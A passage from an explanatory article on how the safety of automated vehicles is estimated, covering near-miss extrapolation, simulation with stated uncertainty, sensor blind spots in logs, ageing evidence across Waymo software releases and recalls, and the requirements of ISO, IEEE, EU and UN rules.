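| −0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 60 |

These curves cannot be reliably told apart with 100 recorded near misses, because an expected count of 4 can easily come out as 2 or 6 by chance. Yet the predicted crash rates differ by a factor of more than 300. With a shape of −0.15, the formula even gives a crash probability of zero. An estimate from this method is therefore of little use without its uncertainty range, and thousands of near misses are needed to make that range useful.

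Even with more data, extrapolating from near misses relies on the assumption that crashes are near misses that went slightly further. This assumption fits drivers who brake a little late better than it fits perception failures. A vehicle that never detects a stopped car goes from normal driving to a full-speed impact, possibly without first producing the many slightly milder events needed to fit the curve. A fleet with excellent braking and one rare blind spot could therefore have a reassuring near-miss record and still crash more often than predicted. Researchers have to test the extrapolation by comparing its prediction with actual crashes, and robotaxi fleets have now had enough minor crashes to test predictions of those.

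### Simulation with stated uncertainty

Simulation can produce as many crashes as engineers want without hurting anyone. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, worked out how far to trust the resulting figure. Their method, developed at the Dutch research institute TNO, estimates risk for one type of scenario at a time, such as a car cutting in:

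risk per hour = scenarios per hour × chance of a crash in one scenario

1. They count how often the scenario occurs in recorded driving.
2. They describe each recorded case by a few numbers, such as speeds and distances, and fit a smooth distribution to them.
3. They draw new cases from that distribution and simulate how the automated system handles them.
4. They then run more simulations of the cases with the lowest TTC and give each result a weight that corrects for having chosen dangerous cases on purpose.

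The fourth step, called importance sampling, greatly reduces the number of simulations needed. If 1 case in 10,000 ends in a crash, plain sampling needs about a million simulations to estimate that probability to within 10%. If half the cases chosen by importance sampling end in a crash and their weights are similar, a few hundred simulations can be enough.

The estimate is statistically uncertain because the number of scenarios varies from hour to hour, the recordings contain only some of the possible cases, and the number of simulations is limited. To measure the effect of the limited recordings, de Gelder and Op den Camp use bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a random sample of the recorded cases, in which some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the crash probability each time.

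Suppose 100 hours of driving contain 200 cut-ins, and the simulated chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000. The estimated risk is then 2 crashes per 10,000 hours. If the count of cut-ins contributes a relative error of 7%, the limited variety of recorded cases 30% and the number of simulations 10%, the combined error is

√(0.07² + 0.30² + 0.10²) = 32%

Running infinitely many simulations would reduce this only to 31%, so the money is better spent on recording more traffic. The method's main practical benefit is that it shows which of these to spend money on. It can also support claims such as 95% confidence that the death rate is below 1 in 10 million hours. However, de Gelder and Op den Camp say a reliable estimate needs far more data than they used in their case study, which tested a speed controller in three types of scenarios.

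The calculated range covers only these three sources, and leaves out errors in the simulation and scenario types that nobody thought to include. If the simulated radar never produces ghost objects or the simulated spray is too thin, extra runs narrow the range around the wrong answer. Engineers therefore need to compare simulated sensor output with recordings from the same place and weather, and to simulate past near misses and check that the outcomes match what happened.

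### When the recorder has the same blind spots

Most fleets use the same sensors to drive and to record near misses. If the perception system fails to detect a cyclist, the vehicle doesn't brake for the cyclist and the log doesn't show a near miss, so the most dangerous errors are the most likely to be missing from the evidence.

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 encounters with cyclists and fails to detect the cyclist in 1% of them. Near misses happen in 20% of those undetected encounters and in 1% of the rest. A software update then raises the share of undetected encounters to 2%.

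| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses with detected cyclists | 990 | 980 |
| Near misses with overlooked cyclists | 200 | 400 |
| True total | 1,190 | 1,380 |
| Total in the log | 990 | 980 |

The log shows a slight improvement, while the true number of near misses has risen by 16%.

Noise has the opposite effect, because it makes ordinary encounters look extreme. Suppose the smallest gap in each encounter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the sensor adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The chance of a gap at least 4 m below the average is 1 in 32,000, but the sensor will record such a gap about once in 430 encounters. A curve fitted to these measurements would greatly overstate the crash rate. The effects of missed objects and noise may partly cancel out, so a plausible overall crash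 rate is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

This problem affects crash records less, because other people also notice a collision. For example, Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries. But it estimates the force of each collision partly from its own sensors' measurements, and it used these estimates to calculate that 41% of its reported crashes changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Crash counts can also be incomplete, as the US regulator suspected in its Tesla investigation.

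The best way to record near misses is with something that doesn't share the vehicle's weaknesses, such as a drone, a roadside camera or an extra sensor of a different type. Developers can also process recordings with slower software that uses later frames to correct earlier ones. If a cyclist becomes visible only when close, this software can trace the cyclist's path backwards and show that the vehicle missed them earlier. It can't recover someone who never appears in the data.

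### Why evidence ages

Every argument from mileage depends on the vehicle and its surroundings staying the same. But a robotaxi company changes its software many times a year and keeps adding roads and cities. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each release to give a clear result. The combined total describes the fleet's history well, but a new release could be worse without changing that total much.

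Under the rule of three, a software release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo says that it drives millions of miles a week, so a release running on the whole fleet could cover that distance in weeks. Demonstrating a low death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles, and the company would have replaced the software by then.

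New places raise the same problem. Insurers handle it with credibility weighting, which combines the new area's record with the older record from elsewhere and gives the new record more weight as miles accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to automated vehicles. The approach is reasonable for setting premiums, but it relies most on the old record at the start, when the vehicle has the least experience in the new conditions.

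A safety record from dry city streets provides little evidence about the conditions involved in two Waymo recalls in 2026. In one, the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a NHTSA recall notice. In the other, the software could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted motorway driving in the meantime. Waymo's published crash comparison excludes motorways.

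A third case shows how hard it is to confirm that a fix has worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the bus had turned off the lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo said that it had updated all affected cars by mid-November 2025. In January 2026, the NTSB began investigating further incidents in Austin. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after the update.

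The query concerns traffic violations, and nothing published so far suggests that sensor noise caused them. The cars responded to the buses but then moved off too soon, which suggests a fault in how the software decides when to proceed. Crash statistics would not reveal such a fault until a car hit a child. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, and in one of them a car drove on while a student was crossing the road.

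Incidents after the update show that it did not completely fix the problem, but counting them is not enough to tell whether it helped. NHTSA also needs to know how often the cars met stopped school buses before and after the update. Suppose the old software committed a violation in 1 of every 200 encounters. Even without a fix, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no violations in 100 test encounters. Waymo would need about 600 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new software has a lower violation rate.

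### What standards and regulations require

Standards and regulations require several kinds of evidence from manufacturers because no single kind is enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the most specific about sensors. Under it, developers must identify the limitations of their sensors and algorithms, find the conditions, such as glare or spray, that trigger dangerous behaviour, and test the system under the known ones. They must then argue that the remaining risk, including the risk from scenarios nobody has identified, is acceptable. They must set a measurable acceptance criterion and derive a test target from it, but the standard does not prescribe one crash rate or mileage for all vehicles.

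IEEE 2846, also from 2022, is narrower in scope. It lists the assumptions a safety model has to include about how other road users may move, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. Developers choose the values. The standard does not cover errors in measuring that movement, so a vehicle can satisfy it and still rely on a faulty sensor.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to show that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Its indicative limit is one death per ten million hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total. The regulation therefore also relies on audits, track and road tests, simulations whose credibility the manufacturer has to demonstrate,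 and reports of safety problems once the vehicles are in service.

The United Nations rules approved in June 2026 take a similar approach, based on a safety case and monitoring in service. The period for objections to the rules was still open in early December 2026 and ends in late January 2027. The competent-driver standard is difficult to test with crash records because the usual benchmarks cover all drivers. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, but it says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers on real roads.
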